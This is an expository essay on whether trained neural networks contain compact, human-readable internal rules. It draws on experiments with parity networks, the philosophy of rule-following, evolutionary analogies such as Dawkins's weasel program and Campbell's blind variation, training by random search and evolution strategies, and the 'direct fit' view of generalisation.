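# Whether trained neural networks must have human-interpretable internal rules

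## What is meant by an internal rule that people can read

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers using examples, and nobody writes down how the network should recognise a face or choose a move in the board game Go. Such networks play Go better than any person and predict how proteins fold, yet their builders often cannot say what procedure produced a given answer. Some researchers conclude that good performance needs no rules inside the system, much as evolution needed no designer. Others think that a system that copes with many new situations must be carrying out some compact procedure, and that patient study could reveal it. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about the words "rule", "contain" and "interpretable", each of which has more than one meaning.

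### Networks and training

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output is $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer might receive the brightness of every pixel, and the last might produce a score for each possible label.

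Training usually starts from random weights. The programmer supplies examples with correct answers and a training error, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates how the error $E$ would change if each weight $w$ rose slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this step many times, and the formula has no term for rules, plans or readability.

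Users want a network to generalise, meaning to give correct answers on cases outside its training set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual practice as fitting the training data, then estimating the true error on held-back examples. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have many more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples. From classical theory, one would expect such a network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

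Neural networks can memorise their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data without changing the training settings, and the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. There was no relation between pictures and labels left to learn, so the networks must have stored the pairs in some form. With the original labels, the same networks reach low error on both the training pictures and new ones, a contrast that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle. A network can therefore reach zero training error whether or not it has learned a regularity.

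Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that the puzzle is unique to neural networks. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 to points on a graph, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The curve is simple when the data are simple, but it can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson's general explanation is that a very flexible model generalises well if it also has a soft preference for simple solutions. He measures simplicity by roughly the number of bits needed to store the solution, which is quite different from how easily a person can understand it.

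### Two ways to detect an odd number of ones

A device that checks whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones could use a lookup table with a row for every possible string. For strings of 20 bits, the table would have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, rows. Another device could use exclusive-or, an operation that takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and continues to the end of the string, which takes 19 operations for 20 bits. For the string 1011, the successive results are 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that the number of ones is odd.

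An internal rule is a compact procedure that a system's inner states carry out and that produces its behaviour. The two devices give identical answers on all 20-bit strings, so no test of their answers could tell them apart, but only the chain of exclusive-ors contains such a rule. Correct behaviour on a finite task therefore does not by itself require an internal rule.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block made the same point on a much larger scale. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and finds each reply by searching the list. It would converse as well as a person but have, he wrote, "the intelligence of a toaster". To the objection that the list would be impossibly long (by his own rough estimate, $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe), Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible,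 because he was challenging a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. That reply suits his purpose, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what is inside an actual trained network, which has to fit in a computer and learn from the examples available.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a finite table can match any conversation of bounded length, so anyone who holds that a machine could never converse like a person has to argue about the time, memory or program size it would need. The essay also reports that several critics have answered arguments from giant tables by saying that, to explain how a program manages to be compact and efficient, we have to suppose that it has abstract concepts and capacities for reasoning inside. The essay calls this reply extremely interesting but takes no position on whether it settles what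 counts as a mind.

In the odd-ones task, each extra bit doubles the table and adds one operation to the chain, so at 100 bits the table has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows and the chain has 99 operations. Someone who fills in the table from examples and sees half of the 20-bit strings still has 524,288 empty rows. Filling each empty row with the answer from the most similar known string would nearly always be wrong, because changing any single bit changes the answer, and so the 20 strings most similar to a given string all have the opposite answer. The table also has no rows for 21-bit strings.

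Any argument that good performance requires an internal rule must therefore start from limits on size or data, or from a demand for generalisation. How much those limits matter depends on the task. Odd-ones is an extreme case. Similarity helps a learner much more with photographs, because those that look alike usually show the same thing.

### Three claims that do not follow from one another

The success of trained networks strongly supports the claim that designers need not supply rules, and few people dispute it. Expert systems, an older kind of program, were built from hand-written if-then statements. Neural networks, by contrast, "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It does not follow that the finished network need not contain any rules. Nor would a lack of rules mean that people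 could not read what the network contains.

An experiment with the odd-ones task shows that a network can contain a rule that nobody put into it. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads a string one bit at a time and carries an inner state forward. They gave it all strings of up to ten bits with the correct answers, and nothing else. At intervals during training, they mapped which inner state each string led to. At first the map grew into a complete tree in which every training string had its own state, much like a lookup table. At about the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the error on longer strings fell suddenly at all lengths at once. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 bits. Its map still had more states than necessary, but removing the duplicates left two,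 one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". Each 1 switches the network between them, which is the exclusive-or chain in another notation.

Gradient descent found this solution without any reward for handling long strings. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that states merge because a network's output varies smoothly with its inner state. If two strings have the same correct answer and the network already gets one right, moving the second string's state closer to the first's improves the second answer. In their theory, two states merge only if they require the same outputs after every possible continuation, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met that condition.

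The result depended on the training conditions. With too few examples, or with initial weights that were too large, the network still fitted its training set, but it remained a tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits. The paper also reports a test of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a different arithmetic task. There was no clear merging in its hidden layer, but there was some in its attention pattern, which governs how it combines parts of the input. The experiment therefore proves that a rule can form where nobody put one, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in large networks.

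People can sometimes read a system that has no internal rule. A lookup table for four-bit strings has 16 rows and no compact procedure, yet anyone can read it in a minute and predict every answer. Nor does unreadability show that a rule is absent. Someone looking at the weights of the odd-ones network would have seen only numbers, and the two-state rule became visible after the researchers mapped the states and merged the duplicates. When people look for rules in a network and find none, the network may have none or their methods may have missed them.

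### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

The question of what it takes for a rule to be "in" a system bears on a distinction in Quine's (1970) *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. A rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior truly, and guides behavior if it helps cause it. Quine imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys in another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, who are guided by neither.

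For Quine, a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, no rule guides a chain of exclusive-ors, which seems too strict for a question about mechanisms. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that there is a middle condition, in which speakers follow rules they cannot put into words. Quine did not rule this out, but he objected that if two grammars allow the same sentences, anyone who claims that a speaker tacitly uses one of them must say what evidence would show which one it is.

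Sellars's *Some Reflections on Language Games* gives a reason to want the middle condition anyway. Sellars concluded that obeying a rule and merely conforming to one cannot be the only options. The plausible idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules leads to a regress, because a learner must understand the rules before obeying them, and so already needs a language in which to state them. The same problem then arises for that language.

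*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) responds to Quine's demand for evidence with the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Suppose a network gives the right city for many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower. It may have memorised each question separately, or one inner component may play a part in all of those answers. On Davies's account, the network has tacit knowledge only in the second case. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by changing an inner state and seeing which answers change. The test clearly separates the odd-ones devices, since altering one row of the table changes one answer out of 1,048,576, while flipping the running result halfway along the chain changes the answer for every string.

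This goes beyond the evidence Quine considered, which was how people are disposed to speak and respond. It also suggests a stricter standard for explanations of networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. A program that counted the ones and checked whether the total was odd would give the same outputs as the exclusive-or chain, but it would fail the stricter standard because it holds a running total where the chain holds a single bit.

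### Senses of "interpretable"

A rule can guide a system and still be of no use to a reader. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers were using "interpretable" for several different properties. Three of them concern how a model works:

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
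- *Decomposability*: each input, number and step has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it always settles on a single solution.

Lipton distinguishes transparency, meaning that people can understand how a model works, from post hoc explanations, which are given after a decision and may be useful without describing the mechanism that produced it. The reasons people give for their own decisions are post hoc explanations.

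He also points out that a model made of explicit rules is not automatically readable. A long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The rule for the odd-ones task takes one line with exclusive-or, but 524,288 clauses, half the length of the full table, if it can only list combinations of bits in the form "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 and so on, or else...". Whether a rule is short therefore depends on the vocabulary used to write it, and Budding notes that a structure with no description in everyday words might have one in a specialised scientific vocabulary.

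In the dispute over trained networks, "human-interpretable" fits best if it means that people can state the procedure a network carries out in terms they can follow, and can use that statement to predict what the network does. This is close to simulatability, but applied to the procedure rather than to every weight. Knowing how gradient descent works does not meet this standard, because the update formula fits on one line but lets people predict almost nothing about a particular network's answers. A small file size does not meet it either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a compressed zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. They say their field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They also accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics, meaning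 rules of thumb that work on only some inputs.

### Where the positions part

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that rules need not come from a designer. The argument from evolution supports this point, because blind variation and selection (changes made without foresight, followed by keeping the ones that help) have produced working eyes and wings with no planner. The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein go further, arguing that a network with enough data can match the world without modelling the rules behind it, which they call direct fit. Others accept that trained networks contain real structure but doubt that any short account could capture it. Opponents of both views argue that a capable system must contain a definite kind of structure, such as a world model (information from which the effects of actions can be predicted). The disagreements depend on questions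 that experiments can test: whether the way people train a network affects how readable it becomes, whether correct answers far outside the training examples require a rule, whether acting with foresight requires an internal plan, and whether the rules that researchers report finding are the ones the network uses.

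## The argument from evolution: adaptation without a planner

Before Darwin, most people who asked why an eye is so well suited to seeing answered that a mind had planned it. R. B. MacKenzie, one of Darwin's critics, complained in 1868 that natural selection put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of wisdom, since on this theory the maker of a perfect machine need not know how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, accepted this description but didn't see it as an objection to the theory. If a process with no knowledge of optics can produce an eye, a process with no knowledge of faces might produce a network that recognises them. The strength of the comparison depends on what selection does and whether training does the same thing.

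### How small improvements add up

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet* to show how selection differs from luck. A program that types 28 characters, choosing each at random from the 26 capital letters and a space, can produce $27^{28}$ different strings, or about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$. A single attempt therefore has about a 1 in $10^{40}$ chance of producing METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about $10^{30}$ years to find the phrase if it started afresh each time.

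His other program kept its partial successes. Programming Praxis' *Dawkins' Weasel* (2014) describes a version that starts from a random string, makes 100 copies, and gives every character in every copy a 5% chance of changing to a random one. The program counts how many characters each copy has in the right place, keeps the best copy, and repeats. In the published sample run, the phrase appeared at step 49, after about 4,900 copies. Dawkins reported a run of 43 generations.

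The last character takes the longest to get right. When 27 are correct, a copy completes the phrase only if the wrong character mutates (probability 0.05), the mutation picks the correct one of 27 possible characters (1/27), and the other 27 stay correct (about 0.26). The combined probability is about 0.0005, so 100 copies have roughly a 5% chance per generation, and the average wait is about 20 generations. About a quarter of the copies keep all 27 correct characters, so the program hardly ever loses one.

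All of this depends on partial credit. If the program could check only whether a string was perfect, every wrong string would score the same, and keeping the best copy would achieve nothing. The psychologist Gary Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card, who may have to try all 10,000 four-digit numbers because a near miss gives no clue. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser has a much easier search, because each trial shows whether to add more or less. Selection without a planner works on problems like the farmer's, and on problems where progress is less smooth if enough partial solutions are worth keeping.

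### The objection that the target was fixed in advance

Dawkins's program contains the phrase it searches for. Creationist critics have objected that an intelligent person therefore supplied the answer, and *Weasel Ware* argues that search without such assistance fails even on problems of moderate size. The critics are right about the program. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal and selects only for short-term survival and reproduction.

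The standard reply, given in the TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1*, is that Dawkins meant to illustrate the difference between cumulative and single-step selection, not to simulate evolution as a whole. That seems fair, though it limits what the example can prove. The arithmetic shows that accumulated improvements can reach a result that fresh guesses never would, but whether a path of small improvements leads to any particular organ is a question for biology. *War of the Weasels* adds that the genetic algorithms used in industry and research, which breed candidate solutions in a similar way, do not start with a precise description of the answer. Their users supply a test of how well a candidate performs, and may be surprised by what passes it.

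Supervised training, in which people provide the correct answers, falls between these cases. The labels specify what the network should output on the training examples, but not the weights or intermediate steps that should produce it. When van Rossem and Saxe trained their network to detect an odd number of ones, they provided the answers for strings of up to ten bits, but not the two-state procedure that the network eventually used. Their target was not the whole solution, as it was in Dawkins's program, so the objection has much less force against the claim that nobody has to put the rule in.

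### Campbell's claim about all new knowledge

The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the argument beyond biology. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he described thinking as trying things out and keeping what works. His account required a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those selected. Campbell later coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for the study of knowledge from this point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*.

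Campbell reasoned that anyone who goes beyond what is already known cannot know beforehand which step will succeed. Some fumbling is therefore unavoidable, and he concluded that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko notes that this can become a tautology, because if "new" just means "not foreseen", new knowledge is unforeseen by definition. He thinks the claim is worth testing when it is about mechanisms, since one can then look for a process that produces a good fit between a system and its surroundings without blind variation and selective retention.

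Campbell explained searches that seem guided as the result of blind trials at several levels. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims in one direction after another until it meets food. A bat sends out sound and detects the echoes, so it can find a wall without flying into it. For Campbell, the bat's sweep of sound is a blind search that replaces blind movement, and the organs that make it possible came from earlier blind trials over many generations. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (1991) generalizes this argument to the claim that all guided search must rest on knowledge gained through earlier variation and selection.

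The bat's sweep also shows why "blind" should not mean "random", because a bat can scan every direction in an orderly way without knowing where the wall is. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022), the theory's best-known later defender, points out that Campbell never required random variation. Simonton had equated blindness with randomness in earlier work and came to regard that as a mistake. He also criticises Campbell for giving examples and suggested criteria instead of the definition the theory needed.

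*La epistemología evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell* (Lamas and Dressino, 2000) quotes a long passage in which Campbell requires that variations arise independently of the conditions in which they occur, and that a correct trial be no more likely at one point in the series than at another. He also rejects the idea that a trial corrects the one before it or "makes use of the direction of error". That last condition makes it harder to describe neural network training as Darwinian.

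### Whether gradient descent is blind

Gradient descent does little else but use the direction of error. With a small step size $\eta$, one update changes the error from $E$ to approximately

$$E - \eta\,\lVert \nabla E \rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla E$, called the gradient, lists the rate at which the error changes with each weight. The procedure can therefore predict, before it takes a small step, that the error will fall and by roughly how much.

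Unlike a step along the gradient, a random change to the weights is about as likely to raise the error as to lower it. In a network with $d$ weights, the slope in a random direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the slope along the gradient, or about one part in 32,000 for a billion weights. A genetic mutation resembles the random change, since nothing calculates beforehand whether it will help the animal.

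Mutation and selection are also blind in a second sense, in that they have no model of the problem they are solving. Gradient descent is blind only in this second sense. An engineer who knows optics can reject most lens designs before building any of them, but gradient descent has no comparable knowledge of cats or grammar. It applies the same formula whether the examples are photographs, sentences or moves in Go.

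Simonton's later work can make this difference more exact. He measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the initial probability of generating it, its final usefulness, and how far its creator knew that usefulness beforehand. If usefulness means a lower training error, a small gradient step scores high on all three. If it means correct answers on new cases, the generalisation that users want, the third number and therefore the product drop towards zero, because the gradient is calculated without those cases.

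Campbell met a similar problem in early artificial intelligence. The Logic Theorist, a program that Herbert Simon helped write in the 1950s, searched for proofs by keeping any transformation that made a formula look more like the desired result. In a passage quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, Campbell said that this method employed "an already achieved" partial truth, and that it missed roundabout solutions in which the similarity first had to decrease. He could have described gradient descent in the same way. The partial truth would be that small improvements usually lead to a good solution, and mathematicians and programmers would have learned it through their own trials. This saves Campbell's theory, but only by moving the blind search from the network to its makers' earlier trials.

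Cziko applies the theory more narrowly. He counts networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating the gradient, as cases of instruction, in which the environment directly shapes a system. He compares them to a blank key that a locksmith pushes into a lock and then files according to the marks it picks up. Selection would mean making a thousand random keys and keeping the one that turns. Cziko also thought that blind variation would often still be needed, because a network could get stuck at a poor solution and need new random starting weights. That worry has faded for large networks. The image networks that memorised random labels, for instance, reached zero training error without any change to their usual settings.

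Ordinary training also has no population. Gabora (2013) made this point against Campbell's theory, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches were not rival members of one generation. Gradient descent likewise revises a single network repeatedly, without choosing among rivals. Selection in the usual sense occurs when engineers train several networks with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-back examples.

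The most obvious difference from nature is that engineers choose what counts as an error, which examples the network trains on and how its units connect. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, they apply the same small set of weights to every part of the picture, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Even the experiment on odd numbers of ones used a network that reads one bit at a time, which suits a task that can be solved by updating a running answer. None of these choices specifies the final procedure, but they make some procedures much easier to reach than others, so a trained network is partly designed.

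The disagreement over blindness matters less than it seems to for the claim that designers need not supply rules. Heylighen and Turchin (1996), in *The trial-and-error method*, argue that keeping the successes produces evolution whether or not foreknowledge guides the trials. The claim requires only that no step depend on someone knowing the finished solution. Gradient descent meets that requirement, even though it doesn't meet Campbell's requirement of blindness.

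### Training by random search

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a "guess-and-check" method that trains networks without gradients. It draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and discards it unless every answer is right. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. On the small image-classification problems where this is feasible, the networks that passed were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. If the gradient supplied some hidden intelligence, the guess-and-check networks should have been much less accurate.

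The method is single-step selection, which would have taken Dawkins's computer $10^{30}$ years. It works here because a vast number of weight settings fit a small training set, so the search does not have to hit a single target. The number of draws needed still grows quickly with the size of the training set. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of $n$ yes-or-no labels right, independently of the others, it would get them all right with probability $2^{-n}$. Ten labels would need about a thousand draws, and forty would need about a trillion. Real networks do not behave quite like coin tosses, but the calculation shows why nobody trains a large network this way.

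A network found by luck can be right about cases it has never seen. Suppose a random draw computes the correct function with probability $p$. A network that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases gets $N$ independent examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Once $N$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$, bad networks that fit all the examples by luck are rarer than correct ones. Even if $p$ is $2^{-100}$, or one draw in about $10^{30}$, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the threshold is only about 6,900 examples. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result, showing that random networks which fit their examples typically generalise if a much narrower network could have produced the labels.

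The test selects among the candidates, but the architecture determines how common good candidates are. If the architecture made the correct function even rarer, the same test would need more examples to find it. This is one way the engineers' choices affect the result even when the weights come from chance.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, tested whether gradient descent tends to find the same functions as random drawing. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of the method, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. In one of their main experiments, they used 10,000 training images and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. With two possible labels, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of answers. They trained networks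 many times to see how often each pattern appeared. Direct random drawing was infeasible at this scale, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, and both favoured simple functions with low error. Some differences remained, and these depended on the training settings.

Later work found that the optimiser matters more in at least one way. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture?*, compared randomly drawn and gradient-trained networks that all fitted small training sets perfectly. Making the networks wider improved generalisation only in the gradient-trained ones, while making them deeper harmed both kinds similarly. So gradient descent seems to make some solutions more likely than others, but much of the ability to generalise is already present in networks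 with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data.

None of this would matter much for modern systems if random search worked only on toy problems. Evolution strategies are a more practical kind of random search. Starting from weights $w$, the method creates $N$ copies, adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and gives each copy a score $R_i$. In its basic form, it then updates the original by

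$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Directions with high scores count for more. Averaged over many copies, the sum points approximately up the slope of the score, so evolution strategies recover a rough gradient from trials alone. Their trials are random, but their updates do use the direction of success. Guess-and-check is closer to what Campbell had in mind.

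Qiu, Gan, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to adjust every weight in language models with up to about 8 billion weights. They tuned models that had already learned from large amounts of text on reasoning tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target. This stage usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and calculates gradients from the rewards. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 noisy copies per update, and reported better results than standard reinforcement-learning methods, with less variation between runs. Each copy has to answer the training questions, which takes a lot of computation, but the method doesn't require calculating gradients or storing the intermediate values needed to calculate them.

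Storing the noise takes additional memory, because each copy has its own random change to every weight. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced this memory by building each table of noise from two much thinner ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version stores 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. This made very large populations practical. The researchers also used the method to train a language model from scratch with whole-number arithmetic, where ordinary gradients are awkward to use.

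Thirty random directions can improve a model with billions of weights, which is surprising because each one captures so little of the slope. Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation in *Neural Thickets*. They found that near the weights of a large, well-trained model, many other settings do better on particular tasks. They drew random changes, kept the best few and had those networks vote on the answer, with results competitive with standard tuning methods. The earlier gradient training had evidently brought the model to a region where helpful random changes are common. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a drawback in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. In their tests, evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on the new task, but the model lost more of its earlier abilities and its weights changed much more.

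These experiments make it hard to believe that the gradient supplies an understanding of the task. Its advantage is mainly that it reduces the computation needed to find a solution, though it also has some influence on which solution training reaches. But the researchers measured scores, which are not enough to tell whether a network found by random search carries out a compact procedure or something closer to a lookup table.

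### Competence without comprehension, and rules without a reader

Dennett describes what natural selection produces as "competence without comprehension". A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to know why this helps. The caddis fly larva builds a sieve, similar in design to a lobster trap, that catches food from running water. People who make lobster traps can usually explain the parts, but Dennett writes that the reasons for the sieve's design are "not represented anywhere", either in the insect's brain or in the process of selection.

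Dennett's own examples suggest that a system can lack comprehension and still have rules inside it. The other half of his argument concerns Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. A Turing machine does this by following rules set out in a table of instructions, which anyone with enough patience can read. The caddis larva lacks a representation of *why* its sieve is built as it is, but this leaves open whether its nervous system carries out a compact building procedure.

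Dennett also expected understanding to come in degrees, and he argued that as a system's competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all. He allowed that people, with the help of language, can represent reasons and plan ahead. In a later book he contrasted Antoni Gaudí, who thought out the Sagrada Familia in advance, with termites, which build a similar-looking mound without an architect. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) objects to denying foresight to the maker of natural things while granting it to the makers of artificial ones. That dispute is about whether planning itself grows out of trial and error, and even if it does, the resulting brain could still contain plans.

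The philosopher Gilbert Ryle came to a related conclusion by logic alone. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule and then applies it. People can consider a rule well or stupidly. If considering it well required first considering another rule, that step would require yet another, and nobody would ever begin to act. Sellars found a regress of the same form in the idea of learning a language by obeying its rules, but Ryle's argument applies to every skilled performance. It is compatible with people sometimes following recipes and maps, activities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* lists among his examples of intellectual operations, but it rules out all skill working that way.

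Many philosophers think the regress proves less than Ryle hoped. Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people can use knowledge without a separate act of consulting it, as when someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door simply turns it. Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is computation on inner symbols, took the challenge seriously, writing that if Ryle was right to reject mechanistic answers to such questions, "I am in trouble". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* cites work by Julia Tanney, who argues that Fodor's replies fail. In machines, at least, the regress clearly stops at the circuits, which make a processor carry out its instructions without a second set of instructions telling it how to read the first.

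The regress therefore rules out a network that must look up a rule before every operation, including each lookup. It does not rule out the chain of exclusive-ors, which carries out a compact procedure without looking anything up. An internal rule in this sense can exist without anyone having written it and without any part of the network reading it.

How a mechanism arose also doesn't determine how well people can understand it. Natural selection produced both the heart, whose pumping most people can follow from a diagram of its chambers and valves, and the human brain, which neuroscientists can explain only in part. The products of artificial selection are similarly mixed. They include evolved electronic circuits, pictures bred by visitors to the website Picbreeder, and Stephen Wolfram's evolved cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by simple rules. The argument from evolution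 establishes that a capable network can arise without anyone putting rules into it. Whether the finished network contains rules, and whether people could read them, depends on what it had to learn and on what training built.

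## The view that networks fit the world without learning its rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, extend the argument from evolution to the finished network. They argue that brains and artificial networks behave well because they fit a huge number of examples with a huge number of adjustable connections, and that neither needs a model of the rules that generated the examples. They write in the abstract that such networks "do not learn simple, human-interpretable rules or representations of the world". They call this kind of learning direct fit, after "direct perception", the psychologist James Gibson's idea that animals pick up what they need for action from their surroundings without first reconstructing the world in their heads.

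### How dense sampling can replace a rule

To warn against flexible models, statistics textbooks often show points scattered around a parabola. A straight line misses the bend, while a curve with too many parameters passes through every point but swings wildly in between. The parabola, $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$, fits well and gives the right answer far beyond the last point. Hasson and colleagues accept this warning for models trained on small samples from a narrow range, but they don't think it applies to a system trained on millions of examples from nearly every situation it will meet.

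Suppose a learner stores the exact height of the wave $y = \sin x$ at points a distance $h$ apart, and estimates the height anywhere else by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points. Its error is at most $h^2/8$, which is 0.125 when the points are one unit apart and about 0.0000001 when they are 0.001 apart. The learner has no formula for a sine wave, and it would fit any other smooth curve about as well.

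Hasson and colleagues describe interpolation as a local process that uses simple heuristics such as averaging or finding the nearest neighbour. As the training examples cover a wider range, fewer new cases fall outside it, so a network's inability to extrapolate matters less, and a problem that seemed to require extrapolation becomes one of interpolation.

The argument also depends on flexible models behaving well between the training points. Hasson and colleagues distinguish direct fit from "explosive overfit", the wildly swinging curve in the textbook picture. The difference is regularisation, meaning any constraint on training that discourages needlessly irregular solutions. Statisticians have found support for this part of the argument. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) discusses methods, such as a weighted average of nearest neighbours, that pass exactly through noisy training points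 and still generalise as well as possible when there is enough data. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* describes double descent, in which adding parameters to a model first raises its prediction error and then lowers it again.

### The sine experiment

To illustrate direct fit, Hasson and colleagues built a network with one input, three layers of 300 units and one output. Each unit connected to every unit in the next layer, giving about 180,600 weights. The network had to predict the height of a sine wave at a given position, a task for which the ideal formula needs only one adjustable number. They trained it on 10,000 slightly noisy examples between −5 and 5, then tested it on 10,000 new positions between −15 and 15. The network was as accurate as the formula inside the training range but did not continue the wave outside it.

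They then imagined a world in which the curve is a sine wave only between −5 and 5. Outside that range it follows a random walk, in which each value differs from the last by a random step. They retrained the same network on 30,000 points from the full range of −15 to 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. The sine formula would have failed on two thirds of the full range.

The second test is more persuasive. The original training points could have come from either world, so a learner that continued the wave would have been right in one and wrong in the other. Extrapolating means assuming that the rule still holds beyond the observed data, and Hasson and colleagues doubt that this assumption is safe for most real-life data.

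They also tested a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. It received 100 successive values of a wave, covering one second, and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but none at exactly 3 or 4. Unlike the first network, the trained LSTM could extend a wave in time, but only at frequencies inside the training range. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

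### Faces and the conditions for success

Their main practical example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It turns the 145,200 numbers that represent a photograph into a list of 128. Training moves the lists for photographs of the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. After training on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, FaceNet could recognise people who were not in those photographs, with 95 to 99% accuracy on common tests.

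Hasson and colleagues explain this as interpolation, with so many faces in the training set that almost any new face falls between known ones. They expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly as many as a person can recognise, would make its performance more like a human's. They report no test of either prediction.

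On their account, direct fit succeeds under five conditions:

- The data come from a world with stable structure.
- The examples cover that world densely and widely.
- The network has enough dimensions to encode what varies.
- The objective function, which is the quantity that training tries to improve, corresponds to something useful.
- Regularisation prevents explosive overfit.

Proponents of this view illustrate the need for structure in the data with an experiment in which image networks memorised random labels but generalised from correct ones. They conclude that the explanation for generalisation lies in the world, not in the network.

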